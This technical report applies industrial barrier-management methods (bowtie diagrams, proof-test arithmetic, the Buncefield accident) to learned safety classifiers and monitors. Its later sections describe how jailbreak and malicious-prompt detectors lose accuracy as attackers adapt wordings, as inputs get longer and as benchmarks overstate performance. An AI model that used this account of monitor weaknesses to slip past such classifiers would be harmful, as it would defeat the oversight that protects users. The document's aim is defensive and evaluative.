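# Monitoring the health of a safety barrier when the barrier is a learned model

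## Safety barriers and how industry checks that they still work

A safety barrier is a measure meant to stop an accident sequence or limit its harm. On an oil platform, the barriers include gas detectors, valves that shut off the flow, firewalls, and the crew members who launch the lifeboats. Many barriers do nothing on an ordinary day, so one can stop working without affecting daily operations. Industries that handle major hazards therefore run health checks, meaning any measurements of whether a barrier still works.

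Some safety barriers are now learned models, which are computer programs that get their behaviour from example data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Chatbot companies use them to block dangerous requests, and hospitals use them to flag patients who are getting worse. A barrier model is a learned model that serves as a safety barrier or as the detecting part of one. It can lose much of its ability to detect danger while it keeps running, answers on time and reports no fault. Engineers have long dealt with this kind of failure in valves and switches, and much of their vocabulary and arithmetic also applies to barrier models.

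### The bowtie and its vocabulary

Engineers often draw the barriers against an accident as a bowtie. The knot in the middle is the loss of control, such as gas escaping from a pipe. Lines run into the knot from each cause on the left (corrosion, a dropped load, excess pressure) and out of it to each consequence on the right, such as a fire. The barriers sit on these lines. Pitblado, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic Barrier Management*, call the ones on the left prevention barriers and the ones on the right mitigation barriers. A relief valve that keeps a vessel from bursting is a prevention barrier, while gas detection is a mitigation barrier because it can only detect gas that has already escaped.

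*Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), a memorandum from Norway's offshore regulator, then named the Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), distinguishes a barrier's function from its elements. The function is the task the barrier has to perform, and the elements are the equipment, people and actions that perform it. In one example, the function is to reduce the risk of explosion. Part of this is keeping leaks short and small, which requires detecting the leak, lowering the pressure in the leaking segment and isolating the segment. Lowering the pressure takes push buttons, control logic and valves. If a control room operator has to start the process by hand, the operator and the operator's actions are barrier elements too.

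A detector alone is therefore rarely a whole barrier. Even a gas detector that works perfectly protects nobody if the valve is stuck or the operator ignores the alarm.

A performance requirement is a checkable statement of what a barrier must do, how reliably and under what conditions. *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (Hauge and Øien, 2016) lists dozens of them, drawn largely from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF's work on offshore projects. For example, an emergency shutdown valve must close within 30 seconds, an infrared gas detector must respond to gas within 4 seconds, and a blowdown valve, which lets gas out of the plant in an emergency, must have a probability below 0.005 of failing when it is needed. PSA adds a security example that is closer to what a learned model does. Cameras must be able to identify a person moving at a given speed through a defined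 zone, including at night and in fog or rain, and the guards must verify the alarm and notify the police within two minutes.

PSA insists on this because many people in the industry use "barrier" for anything that might help, and nobody can write a verifiable requirement for so broad a category. It therefore doesn't count a written procedure as a barrier element, but Hauge and Øien do if the operator needs it in hand while acting. They also want to reserve "barrier" for measures that act after something has gone wrong, which is narrower than the usual reading of the bowtie's left side. These disputes matter less than settling on one definition and attaching a requirement to everything it covers.

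In *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) report that they and their fellow inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive have found a gap in offshore practice. Equipment typically has performance requirements and mature arrangements for checking them, but the critical tasks that people perform generally have neither. An inspector can therefore verify that an alarm sounds but has no standard for judging how the operator responds.

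A degradation factor is a condition that makes a barrier less effective. Joseph, who led a process safety team at a gas liquefaction company in Trinidad and Tobago, draws these factors on the bowtie as side branches that lead to the barrier (*Use of Live Barrier Models to Manage Risk*, 2021). Her examples include mechanical failure, human factors and the loss of power or cooling. Each side branch has a degradation control, a measure that protects the barrier itself, such as a backup power supply for an electric fire pump. PSA uses a broader term, "performance-influencing factors", and asks companies to know when they cannot expect a barrier to function at all. For instance, rough weather can make it impossible to launch the rescue boat for a person overboard.

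### Failures that stay hidden

Some failures are obvious right away. An emergency shutdown valve needs power to stay open, and stored energy closes it when the power goes. If the power supply fails, the valve shuts, production stops, and the crew notices within minutes. But if the valve seizes open, gas flows through it as before and nothing in the production data changes, so the crew will learn of the fault only when they need the valve to close.

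A hidden failure is one that shows only when somebody tests the barrier or needs it. These failures are particularly awkward in detectors. A gas detector with a cut cable can report a fault, but one whose sensor no longer responds to gas reports no gas, just as a working detector does when there is none. Technicians look for hidden failures with periodic proof tests, in which they close a valve on purpose, for example, or hold test gas to a sensor.

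The worst outcome of a proof test is a pass on a barrier that does not work. This happened at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912. Two devices guarded the tank against overfilling. A gauge showed the level on a screen in the control room and set off alarms at three heights. An independent high-level switch, set above those heights, was meant to sound a final alarm and close the pipeline valves automatically. *Buncefield* (2011), the official account by the Competent Authority, the two agencies that jointly regulate such sites, describes how both devices failed.

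The gauge stuck at 03:05. The screen kept showing a steady level below all three alarms, which the supervisors habitually relied on. By 05:37, petrol was spilling from the top of the tank. The vapour spread into a cloud about 360 metres across. When someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01, the firewater pump started, and a spark from it probably set off the explosion. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by then. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

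The high-level switch had a test lever that was horizontal in normal operation. A technician could raise it to simulate a full tank and check that the alarm circuit responded. The maker also sold the switch for detecting nearly empty tanks, and in that use technicians tested it by lowering the lever. On a switch set up to detect a full tank, lowering the lever disabled the whole device. The design relied on a padlock to hold the lever horizontal between tests. The firm that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and did not fit it. After a test, the lever could therefore stay down or fall by itself, and the switch was left disabled even though it had passed its tests. After the accident, the maker added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal.

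The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, often without logging the fault, and the operations manager did not know how often it stuck. Because the gauge was unreliable, the depot depended more heavily on the switch, but nobody had considered the two weaknesses together. The Competent Authority also notes that later versions of the gauging system, already on the market, could raise an alarm when the level reading did not agree with the filling data, as happens when a gauge sticks while fuel is flowing in.

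### The arithmetic of the proof test

How often should an operator test a barrier whose failures are hidden? The standard calculation needs two numbers: L, the rate of hidden failures per hour, and T, the number of hours between proof tests. The average probability of failure on demand, meaning the chance that the barrier does not work at the moment when an accident calls for it, is then about

L × T / 2

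A barrier works right after it passes a test. If it fails at a constant rate of L per hour, the chance that it has failed t hours later is 1 − e^(−L × t), which is close to L × t when L × t is small. With a test every T hours, this chance rises in an almost straight line from zero to about L × T just before the next test, so its average over the interval is about L × T / 2. The average is the relevant figure because an emergency can happen at any time in the interval.

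If L is 0.000002 per hour, which is one failure in about 57 years, and the barrier is tested once a year (T = 8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.00876. The barrier would fail on about nine demands in a thousand, which is too many for a blowdown valve that has to stay below 0.005. Solving for T at that limit gives a longest test interval of 5,000 hours, or about seven months.

The formula holds only if failures occur at random and at a constant rate, with no wear and no bad batches. It also assumes that the test finds every hidden failure, and that the test and any repair that follows leave the barrier in full working order.

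Small departures from these assumptions can have a large effect. Suppose the yearly test can find only nine in ten failures, and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years. The failures that the test can find contribute 0.9 × 0.00876, or about 0.0079, to the probability of failure. The others contribute 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 / 2, or about 0.0088. The total is about 0.017, nearly double the probability if the test found every failure. At Buncefield, the assumption that the barrier is restored after testing did not hold. Once a technician left the lever down, the probability of failure was 1, and more frequent testing would only have created more opportunities for the same error.

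Pitblado and colleagues calculate the risk along a line of the bowtie by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event, the failure probabilities of all the barriers on the line, and the consequence. If a barrier with a failure probability of 0.01 stops working, its factor rises to 1 and the risk along the whole line rises a hundredfold, even though the plant looks the same.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and Hauge and Øien warn that failures with a shared cause are sometimes the main contributor in systems with a spare. Suppose either of two valves from the example above can stop the flow, and both are tested at the same time once a year. If they fail independently, neither works about 0.0001 of the time, from (L × T)² / 3. If one failure in ten hits both valves at once, the shared failures alone contribute about 0.0009, so the second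 valve adds much less protection than the independent calculation suggests.

### How companies keep track

Norway publishes proof test results for its whole offshore industry in RNNP, a yearly report on the level of risk in Norwegian petroleum activities. The edition with data for 2025 is Havtil (2026). Havtil is the current name of the regulator that wrote the barrier memorandum. RNNP gives the fraction of tests that failed and compares it with a norm that the industry has chosen for itself.

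| Barrier element | Average tests per facility | Mean share of failed tests | Industry norm | Facilities above the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire detection | 452 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 3 of 73 |
| Gas detection | 238 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 10 of 73 |
| Shutdown valve on riser (pipe to the seabed) | 19 | 0.016 | 0.010 | 9 of 70 |
| Blowdown valve | 50 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 20 of 65 |
| Deluge valve (fire water) | 27 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 12 of 73 |
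| Pressure safety valve | 71 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 14 of 71 |

Detection does well in these figures, but several kinds of valve do not. The mean share is an average over facilities, so a platform with ten tests counts as much as one with a thousand. It can therefore differ from the overall share, which Havtil also calculates by dividing all failures by all tests. Results also vary widely between facilities. Only 9 of the 70 facilities exceeded the norm for riser valves, but they were enough to push the mean above it.

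The small number of tests is a more serious limit. If a facility tests its riser valves 19 times a year, a single failure raises its failure share from zero to 5%, five times the norm. A perfect record is also weak evidence of reliability, since valves with a true failure rate as high as 15% would still pass all 19 tests about one time in twenty. Hauge and Øien therefore say that an operator must pool tests of comparable valves over a fairly long period before judging whether they meet a reliability requirement.

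Under the formula's assumptions, the average probability of failure on demand is half the share of failed tests, because a proof test comes at the end of the interval, when the chance of a hidden failure is highest, near L × T. A share of 0.005 for gas detection would therefore correspond to an average of about 0.0025. This estimate holds only if the tests happen on time. A yearly test that slips by six months raises the average probability of failure by half. Havtil reports that the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed facilities, measured in hours, nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, and that several facilities had not kept to their own schedules for safety-critical work.

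Test statistics describe a population of valves over years, but someone approving welding work next to a gas line wants to know the state of the barriers in that area today. Hauge and Øien describe the barrier status panel for this purpose. On the Goliat platform in the Barents Sea, a panel marks every safety-critical component green, yellow or red, based on fault alarms, records of manually blocked components, open repair orders and overdue tests. An overdue test counts because it makes the status less certain, even when no fault is known. Some operators also display the last test result as recent history, although it does not necessarily show the valve's current condition.

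The simplest rule for combining the colours gives each system, and then each area, the worst colour found within it. Hauge and Øien show that counting red components can mislead. If a crew repairs many unimportant components while a few critical ones fail, the count falls even though the risk has risen. Less frequent checks supplement the panel. At the Norwegian company Statoil, experts reviewed the condition of each barrier system every month or two, and a thorough technical verification took place about every five years.

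Joseph uses three grades. A barrier is effective if it has no known defect that can affect its function, partially effective if it works but has a defect that may soon matter, and impaired if it no longer meets its performance requirement. Her rules downgrade a barrier with an overdue inspection to partially effective, provided something else, such as redundant equipment, covers for it. An impaired barrier needs a compensating measure, which is a temporary step that restores protection, such as portable gas detectors, a ban on nearby work or a partial shutdown. PSA requires such measures to actually reduce risk for the affected function. A barrier model needs its own status rules because it has no maintenance log to take them from.

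Real incidents also provide evidence of whether barriers work, and Pitblado and colleagues think this source is among the least used. A large facility may have over a hundred near misses a year. In each, some barrier failed and presumably another worked, under real conditions rather than those of a test. This makes the evidence stronger than a scheduled measurement, but it covers only the barriers involved in the incident.

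How often to look depends on how fast a barrier decays. Pitblado and colleagues sort barriers into bands, which they offer as typical examples:

| Degradation | Typical time | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Under 1 year | Gas detection, emergency lighting, most human barriers, procedures without refresher training |
| Medium | 1 to 5 years | Emergency shutdown systems, flare systems, safety documentation, pipes and vessels under rapid corrosion |
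| Slow | Over 5 years | Relief valves, firewalls, dikes around tanks |
| Static | Life of the facility | Separation distances |

A gas detector works continuously in a changing atmosphere, and its sensor head degrades. A shutdown valve has no calibration to maintain. Relief valves have low failure rates and are typically inspected every five years. By this reasoning, a barrier model belongs with the gas detectors, because it works continuously on changing inputs and depends on a past calibration.

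### Three kinds of barrier model

There are three main kinds of barrier model. A classifier sorts single items, such as requests to a chatbot or files in an upload, and blocks the ones it flags. A monitor tracks something over time, such as a patient's vital signs or the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), and raises an alert. An assistant advises an operator, who makes the decision. A classifier that blocks automatically can be a complete barrier. Monitors and assistants usually handle only detection, and a person has to do the rest.

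Most classifiers and monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that the barrier model does not flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Suppose 10,000 files arrive in a day and 100 of them are dangerous. If a classifier flags 80 of the dangerous files and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, its miss rate is 20% and its false alarm rate is 2%. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms.

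The false alarm rate and the miss rate can both change while the model stays the same, because of drift, which is a change over time in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. For example, a hospital may buy new laboratory equipment, or attackers may learn to phrase their requests differently. Staff soon notice a rise in false alarms because they have to deal with each one. A rise in the miss rate is a hidden failure, because a dangerous file that gets through looks like a harmless one. The closest equivalent to a proof test is to insert cases whose correct answers are known and check whether the barrier responds.

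## Stating what the model must do as a barrier

A performance requirement makes sense only for something that is part of a barrier. Many models in hazardous industries are not part of one, because they forecast, summarise or advise and the barrier would work without them. An operator therefore has to determine whether a model is part of a barrier before setting limits for it.

### Deciding whether the model is a barrier

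*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025) distinguishes three roles for a model. The model can be a technical barrier element, for example if it shuts down equipment when an accident develops. It can monitor the condition of other barrier elements. It can also help operators with safety-critical tasks, such as working out the state of the plant during a flood of alarms. In the last two roles, the model affects how well a barrier works but is not part of it.

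A thought experiment usually settles whether a model is a barrier element or only influences the barrier. Suppose a dangerous case arrives and the model gives no warning. If the remaining equipment and people would still detect the danger and act in time, as reliably as the performance requirement specifies, the model only influences the barrier. Otherwise it is a barrier element, even if its supplier calls it something else.

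*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes an operator aid in which a learned model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, while a separate emergency shutdown system runs on conventional logic. If the model fails, the shutdown system still works. The designers place the model at usage level D in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety (safety that depends on a control system working correctly). The levels run from A1, for a model that makes automatic decisions inside a safety system, to D, for one that cannot affect the safety function. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, the German occupational safety body KAN noted that the draft levels reflected a model's possible influence on the safety function and ignored the actual risk of the whole system. An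 operator therefore can't use a level to determine how good the model has to be.

The answer can also change while the model stays the same. If a hospital installs a monitor that warns of deteriorating patients but keeps its nurses' rounds as they were, the monitor is an aid. If the hospital later halves the rounds because the monitor seems to work, patients depend on it between rounds, and it has become a barrier element. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, warns that companies may adopt AI to raise throughput or employ less skilled operators, who may lack the time or knowledge to spot its errors.

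Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) describe a less visible version in *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report by the Norwegian company DNV for Havtil. A company may cite a model's continuous analysis of plant data as a reason to test its equipment less often. For the barrier whose failure probability was 0.00876 with yearly tests, testing every two years doubles that probability to about 0.0175. The model would have to find half of all hidden failures promptly to offset the increase. Once the company relies on the model to do that, the model needs a performance requirement.

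Havtil states in *Follow up of artificial intelligence and safety*, a letter to the companies it regulates, that AI in a barrier function must meet the same requirements for reliability, availability, integrity, robustness and independence as any other barrier element. It also requires tests to cover faults and accident situations as well as normal operation, and a maintenance programme to monitor performance.

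If the model is only an aid, the company should claim no risk reduction for it and show that the barrier meets its requirement without it. The company still has to check whether the model has side effects. The IET, a British engineering institution, points out in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that an AI system can increase the number of demands on a safety system, and each demand is another chance for that system to fail.

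### Whether a learned model may carry a safety function

Ringstad and colleagues, Markussen and colleagues, and Adelard agree that a company must assess a model together with the system around it, and that adding a human supervisor does not by itself make the model safe. Yet Havtil reports in *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry* that many companies count on someone always being there to step in when the AI fails.

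Sources differ on how far a learned model may perform a safety function itself. Markussen and colleagues do not expect learned models to do so in the petroleum industry soon. Safety functions there have fairly simple logic, such as shutting down when the pressure passes a limit, so the extra complexity of a learned model is hard to justify. They can imagine a later exception, in which a model is added to a safety function that only a person can activate today.

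Adelard also judges that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional technology, but it allows more ways to justify using one. A company could argue that the system tolerates the model's failures, that other components or people keep those failures from causing harm, or that the model, though it may cause a hazard, prevents or reduces greater risks. Ringstad and colleagues go furthest in principle by treating a model that intervenes by itself as one more barrier element, but they give no figure for how reliable it must be and acknowledge that practical methods still need work.

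Much of the caution comes from the way engineers justify safety software. According to Markussen and colleagues, engineers don't calculate a failure probability for it. The standards prescribe such strict methods for specifying, writing and checking the code that engineers treat dangerous software failures as negligible next to hardware failures. Nobody can trace a learned model's behaviour back to a specification, so Adelard finds it more practical to treat the model's failures as random. Measured error rates then make up a large part of the evidence.

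Those rates look poor compared with the usual targets. In *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the US National Academies note that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, an image recognition test, while critical subsystems can have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They call the gap "essentially impossible to bridge" through statistical learning alone.

The comparison is fair for something like flight control, but it is too severe for many barriers, which operate alongside others and need to reduce the risk only by a modest factor. Markussen and colleagues report that the standards recommend crediting a barrier that needs human activation with a risk reduction factor of at most 10, which means the operator should assume that it fails on at least one demand in ten. A model that misses 5% of dangerous cases does better than that if the 5% holds up in operation,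 but the main difficulty is showing that it does.

The groups also disagree partly because they have different hazards in mind. A simple sensor can detect excess pressure, but no simple rule recognises a dangerous request to a chatbot. Adelard remarks that if engineers could specify the right answer for every input, they could probably do the job without AI. Where the realistic alternative is a much weaker barrier or none, the argument about greater risks becomes the relevant one, and making it requires a figure for how much risk the model removes. Companies cannot yet take that figure from a finished standard. ISO/IEC is still preparing its specification *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and the part on examples was still a committee draft in April 2026.

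### Writing the requirement

Suppose a classifier scores 1,000,000 requests to a chatbot every day, and 100 of them are dangerous. It flags 95 of the dangerous requests and about 5,000 (0.5%) of the harmless ones. The company holds each flagged request for a reviewer.

The classifier's overall accuracy, the share of all requests it gets right, is 99.5%. A program that never flags anything would reach 99.99%, because it would be wrong only about the 100 dangerous requests. Dangerous requests are so rare that accuracy depends almost entirely on false alarms. If the classifier's miss rate rose from 5% to 50%, its accuracy would fall by less than 0.005 percentage points.

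Precision, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous, is also a bad basis for a limit because it depends on how common dangerous requests are. Here it is just under 2%. If attackers sent 10 dangerous requests a day instead of 100, it would drop to about 0.2% with the classifier unchanged. The requirement should instead use the miss rate and the false alarm rate, which do not depend on how common dangerous requests are.

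An AI component will get some inputs wrong, and Adelard points out that it will therefore fail any requirement written in absolutes. A requirement that somebody can verify has to state the range of inputs and the acceptable performance, which may differ by type of error. For the example, it might look like this:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Dangerous cases | Requests for practical help in making a weapon that could kill many people, under a written definition that includes decided borderline cases |
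| Miss rate | At most 10% at a false alarm rate of 0.5% |
| Coverage | At least 94% of requests |
| Time to respond | A score before the chatbot's answer goes out, and a reviewer's decision within an hour |
| Subgroups | A miss rate of at most 20% in each supported language and on long inputs |

Defining a dangerous case probably takes the most work. Adelard observes that the training data act as the model's real specification, and they may not match what the written requirement means. If two reviewers disagree about whether a request is dangerous, nobody can say whether the classifier was wrong to let it through. Borderline cases that have already been decided give those who label the data and those who check the model the same standard.

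A limit on the miss rate means little without a fixed false alarm rate, because a classifier could meet it by flagging everything. The 0.5% false alarm rate depends on how much work the reviewers can do. At two minutes per request, reviewing about 5,100 flagged requests a day takes 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

The company should keep the measured false alarm rate fixed rather than the confidence threshold. Adelard warns that nobody should read a model's confidence value as a probability, and that retraining can change a model's behaviour on any input. A threshold of 0.8 may therefore give different false alarm and miss rates in the next version, so the company has to measure both again after every update.

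Coverage belongs in the requirement because a dangerous request that bypasses the classifier does as much harm as one it misjudges. For example, an old version of the app might send requests by a route that has no classifier.

The time limit also needs a rule for late scores. If the chatbot waits for the score, a stalled classifier behaves like the shutdown valve that closes when the power fails. Users notice the delay, but nothing dangerous gets through. If the chatbot answers without waiting, the company should count the request as unscored.

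Subgroup limits prevent a good average from hiding a high miss rate in one subgroup. Suppose 90 of 100 dangerous requests are in English, where the classifier misses 2%, and 10 are in other languages, where it misses 32%. It misses 1.8 and 3.2 requests on average, or 5% overall, well within the general limit. But attackers can choose their language. If half the dangerous requests were in other languages, the same model would miss 17% overall. This is why Adelard wants the description of a model's operating environment to include the distribution of inputs as well as their limits.

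### From the model to the whole barrier

A classifier that only flags requests is one part of a barrier, like a gas detector, even if it meets all its limits. Ringstad and colleagues criticise risk assessments that test a model's predictions under laboratory-like conditions and leave out the routines around the model.

The whole barrier in the example works only if five things happen in turn. The dangerous request has to arrive by a route that the classifier covers, the classifier has to be running, it has to flag the request, the reviewer has to confirm the danger, and the block has to take effect before the hold expires. The chance that all five happen is the product of their probabilities, each one conditional on the steps before it:

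0.94 × 0.999 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.79

The barrier stops about 79% of dangerous requests. If dangerous requests are as common on the unscored routes as on the scored ones, about 106 arrive each day, and the barrier stops 84 of them and lets about 23 through (the figures are rounded).

| Link | Probability | Dangerous requests lost per day | Whole barrier if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
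| Coverage | 0.94 | 6.4 | 0.84 |
| Classifier running | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| Classifier flags the request | 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.83 |
| Reviewer confirms | 0.90 | 9.5 | 0.87 |
| Action in time | 0.98 | 1.7 | 0.80 |

The reviewers have the lowest of the five figures, so improving them offers the largest possible gain. Whether to start there depends on what each improvement would require. Raising coverage from 0.94 to 0.99 might require only sending the old app's traffic through the classifier. That would bring the whole barrier to 0.83, the same gain as a classifier that never missed anything would give. Raising the reviewers' figure from 0.90 to 0.95 would have the same effect. More reliable servers would achieve almost nothing, although uptime is the easiest of the five to measure.

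A health check of the classifier alone would find a miss rate of 5%, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 20. The whole barrier fails on 21% of dangerous requests, so its factor is only 4.7, less than half the maximum of 10 that the standards allow for a barrier with human activation. A perfect classifier would raise it only to 5.8. The check would also not detect problems elsewhere in the chain. If tired reviewers confirmed only 60% of the dangerous requests they saw, the whole barrier would work on only 52% of dangerous requests, while the classifier's miss rate stayed at 5%.

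The calculation does not assume that the links are independent, but each figure has to come from the right cases. The reviewers' 0.90 must be measured on dangerous requests that the classifier has flagged, mixed in with the usual false alarms. A test on obvious examples would probably give a higher number. Similarly, coverage must be the share of dangerous requests that the classifier scores. If attackers found the unscored routes and sent 20 requests a day through them, the whole barrier would stop only about 70% of dangerous requests, even if coverage of all traffic were still 94%.

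Changing one link can also change the next. Suppose the company lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 98% of dangerous requests and flags 2% of harmless ones. The reviewers now face about 20,000 requests a day. If the extra load reduces their figure from 0.90 to 0.85, the figure for the whole barrier falls from 0.79 to 0.77, even though the classifier misses fewer dangerous requests.

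The company could instead block flagged requests automatically. Without the reviewer and the hold, the chain is 0.94 × 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.89. But the chatbot would then refuse about 5,000 harmless requests a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the users need and how bad a missed request could be.

The same arithmetic gives the limit on the miss rate. Suppose the company keeps its reviewers and decides that the barrier must stop about three in four dangerous requests. If the other links stay the same and the classifier misses 10%, the whole barrier stops 74.5%, so 10% is the highest acceptable miss rate. If coverage fell to 90%, the classifier could miss no more than about 6% for the barrier to stop the same share of dangerous requests.

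## How a model's detection gets worse without anyone noticing

A classifier that meets its performance limits when it goes into service may miss dangerous cases far more often a year later, even if nobody has changed it. This can happen because of faults in the surrounding software or changes in the requests, files or patients that the model has to score.

Such a decline barely changes the total number of flagged requests an operator sees each day. The chatbot company's classifier flags 95 of the 100 dangerous requests it scores daily, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. If its miss rate rises from 5% to 50%, the total falls from about 5,095 to 5,050, a smaller change than the normal day-to-day variation. The reviewers, who confirm 90% of the dangerous requests they see, would confirm about 45 a day instead of 86. They might notice that drop, but it would also occur if attackers had lost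 interest, and that explanation is more welcome.

Four external degradation factors can raise the miss rate in this way:

| Degradation factor | Example | What may show | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs of a new kind | Users start to paste in whole documents | Longer or unfamiliar inputs, sometimes more false alarms | Misses among the new inputs |
| A changed relation between input and danger | A newly published software flaw makes a routine question risky | Incidents and complaints, often much later | Everything in the inputs and scores, which look as before |
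| Opponents who adapt | Attackers share a wording that gets through | Fewer confirmed attacks | The attacks that now succeed |
| Use in conditions that the tests did not include | Conversations run to a hundred messages | The length of the conversations | Weaker safeguards late in them |

### Inputs of a new kind

A learned model picks up patterns that separate the dangerous examples from the harmless ones in its training data, and some of those patterns have nothing to do with danger. If all the harmless examples are office emails, a classifier can score well by recognising emails. The usual test will not reveal this, because it uses examples held back from the same data.

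*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, compares two ways of testing classifiers that detect malicious prompts. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. In the usual test, the classifier had been trained on other prompts from the same datasets. In the stricter test, Fomin trained the classifier on 17 of the datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

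The study measures performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Across classifiers built on four language models, the AUC was between 0.996 and 0.999 in the usual test and between 0.829 and 0.920 in the stricter one. The usual test overstated the AUC by 0.080 to 0.165. Out of every 1,000 pairs of one malicious and one harmless prompt, the classifiers ranked at most 4 wrongly when the prompts came from familiar sources, and between 80 and 171 when they came from unfamiliar ones.

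Results also vary widely around the averages. In a comparison of six datasets, accuracy dropped by 1 to 25 points. A classifier built on one language model caught 98.9% of one collection of attacks against AI agents, while one built on a smaller model caught none. Operators can't predict from the average how well a classifier will do on their own traffic.

The cause of the gap is less clear. A separate program correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so a classifier could have used those differences between datasets as a shortcut. But when Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, performance hardly changed, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

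An input can be new to a model simply because of its length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The team used probes, small classifiers that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Probes need little extra computation because the language model produces these numbers anyway. The team trained most of its probes on short prompts and then tested them on very long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

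| Probe | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that takes the highest average over short stretches | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

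The first probe fails on long prompts because it uses a plain average. A 200-token request makes up a fifth of a 1,000-token prompt but only about 0.02% of a 900,000-token one, so it hardly changes the average. The first two probes almost never raised an alarm on long prompts of any kind. If users began to send longer prompts, an operator would see a false alarm rate close to zero and could mistake it for good performance.

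Both remedies in the table have drawbacks. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Taking the highest score instead of an average gives a long harmless prompt many more chances to set off a false alarm, and one probe of this type missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Still, the team could fix the problem once it had tested for it, and its findings shaped the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

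### A changed relation between input and danger

A model can get worse at detection when the same inputs come to mean something different. Suppose a monitor has learned that certain readings mean a mild infection, and then a new disease arrives in which patients with those readings collapse within hours. The monitor still gives these patients a low score. Comparing this month's inputs or scores with last month's would not reveal the error, because neither has changed. Someone would find it only by learning what happened to the patients.

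An operator can also change the relation by redefining danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes new clinician-reviewed guidelines for responding to people who show signs of psychosis or mania. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated GPT-5 followed the guidelines 92% of the time and the previous version 27%. The 27% reflects a new standard and cases that OpenAI picked because models were likely to fail them, rather than any deterioration in the previous version. Experts who applied such standards agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, so a measured miss rate depends partly on who decides what counts as a miss.

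OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary request may mean something else after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent, sometimes in a separate conversation. ChatGPT now keeps short, temporary notes about such signs. A classifier that scores one message at a time has no access to these notes, and its score may be reasonable given only that message.

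### Opponents who adapt

Unlike a gas detector, a classifier faces attackers who look for its weak spots. They keep the wordings that get past it and share them. The miss rate can then rise even though the classifier treats every request as before, as in the earlier example of the switch to other languages.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best record of such a shift over time. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it would normally refuse. The team collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023, trained a detector on the first month, and ran it unchanged on the other nine. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The detector would still have met the example company's limit of 10%, even though the share of jailbreaks it missed had grown more than 25-fold.

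The team then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts: whatever it had flagged counted as a jailbreak and everything else as harmless. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as low as retraining with human labels. The method is attractive because it needs no reviewers after the first month. It works only if the detector starts out good enough, as the miss rates at a false alarm rate of 1% show:

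| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |

With only one week of human labels, weekly retraining made the detector worse than leaving it alone, although it still helped at a stricter false alarm rate of 0.3%. The danger is that each missed attack enters the next training set labeled as harmless, so the new version learns the old one's mistakes.

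Retraining also fails on attacks unlike any in the detector's training data. In tests on two such types of attack, both computer-generated, the detector that was retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of those that had produced a harmful answer. A second method, which checks whether a prompt actually makes a model give harmful answers, caught 51% and 79%. This method has to wait for the model's answer, so it is better suited to discovering new attacks than to blocking them.

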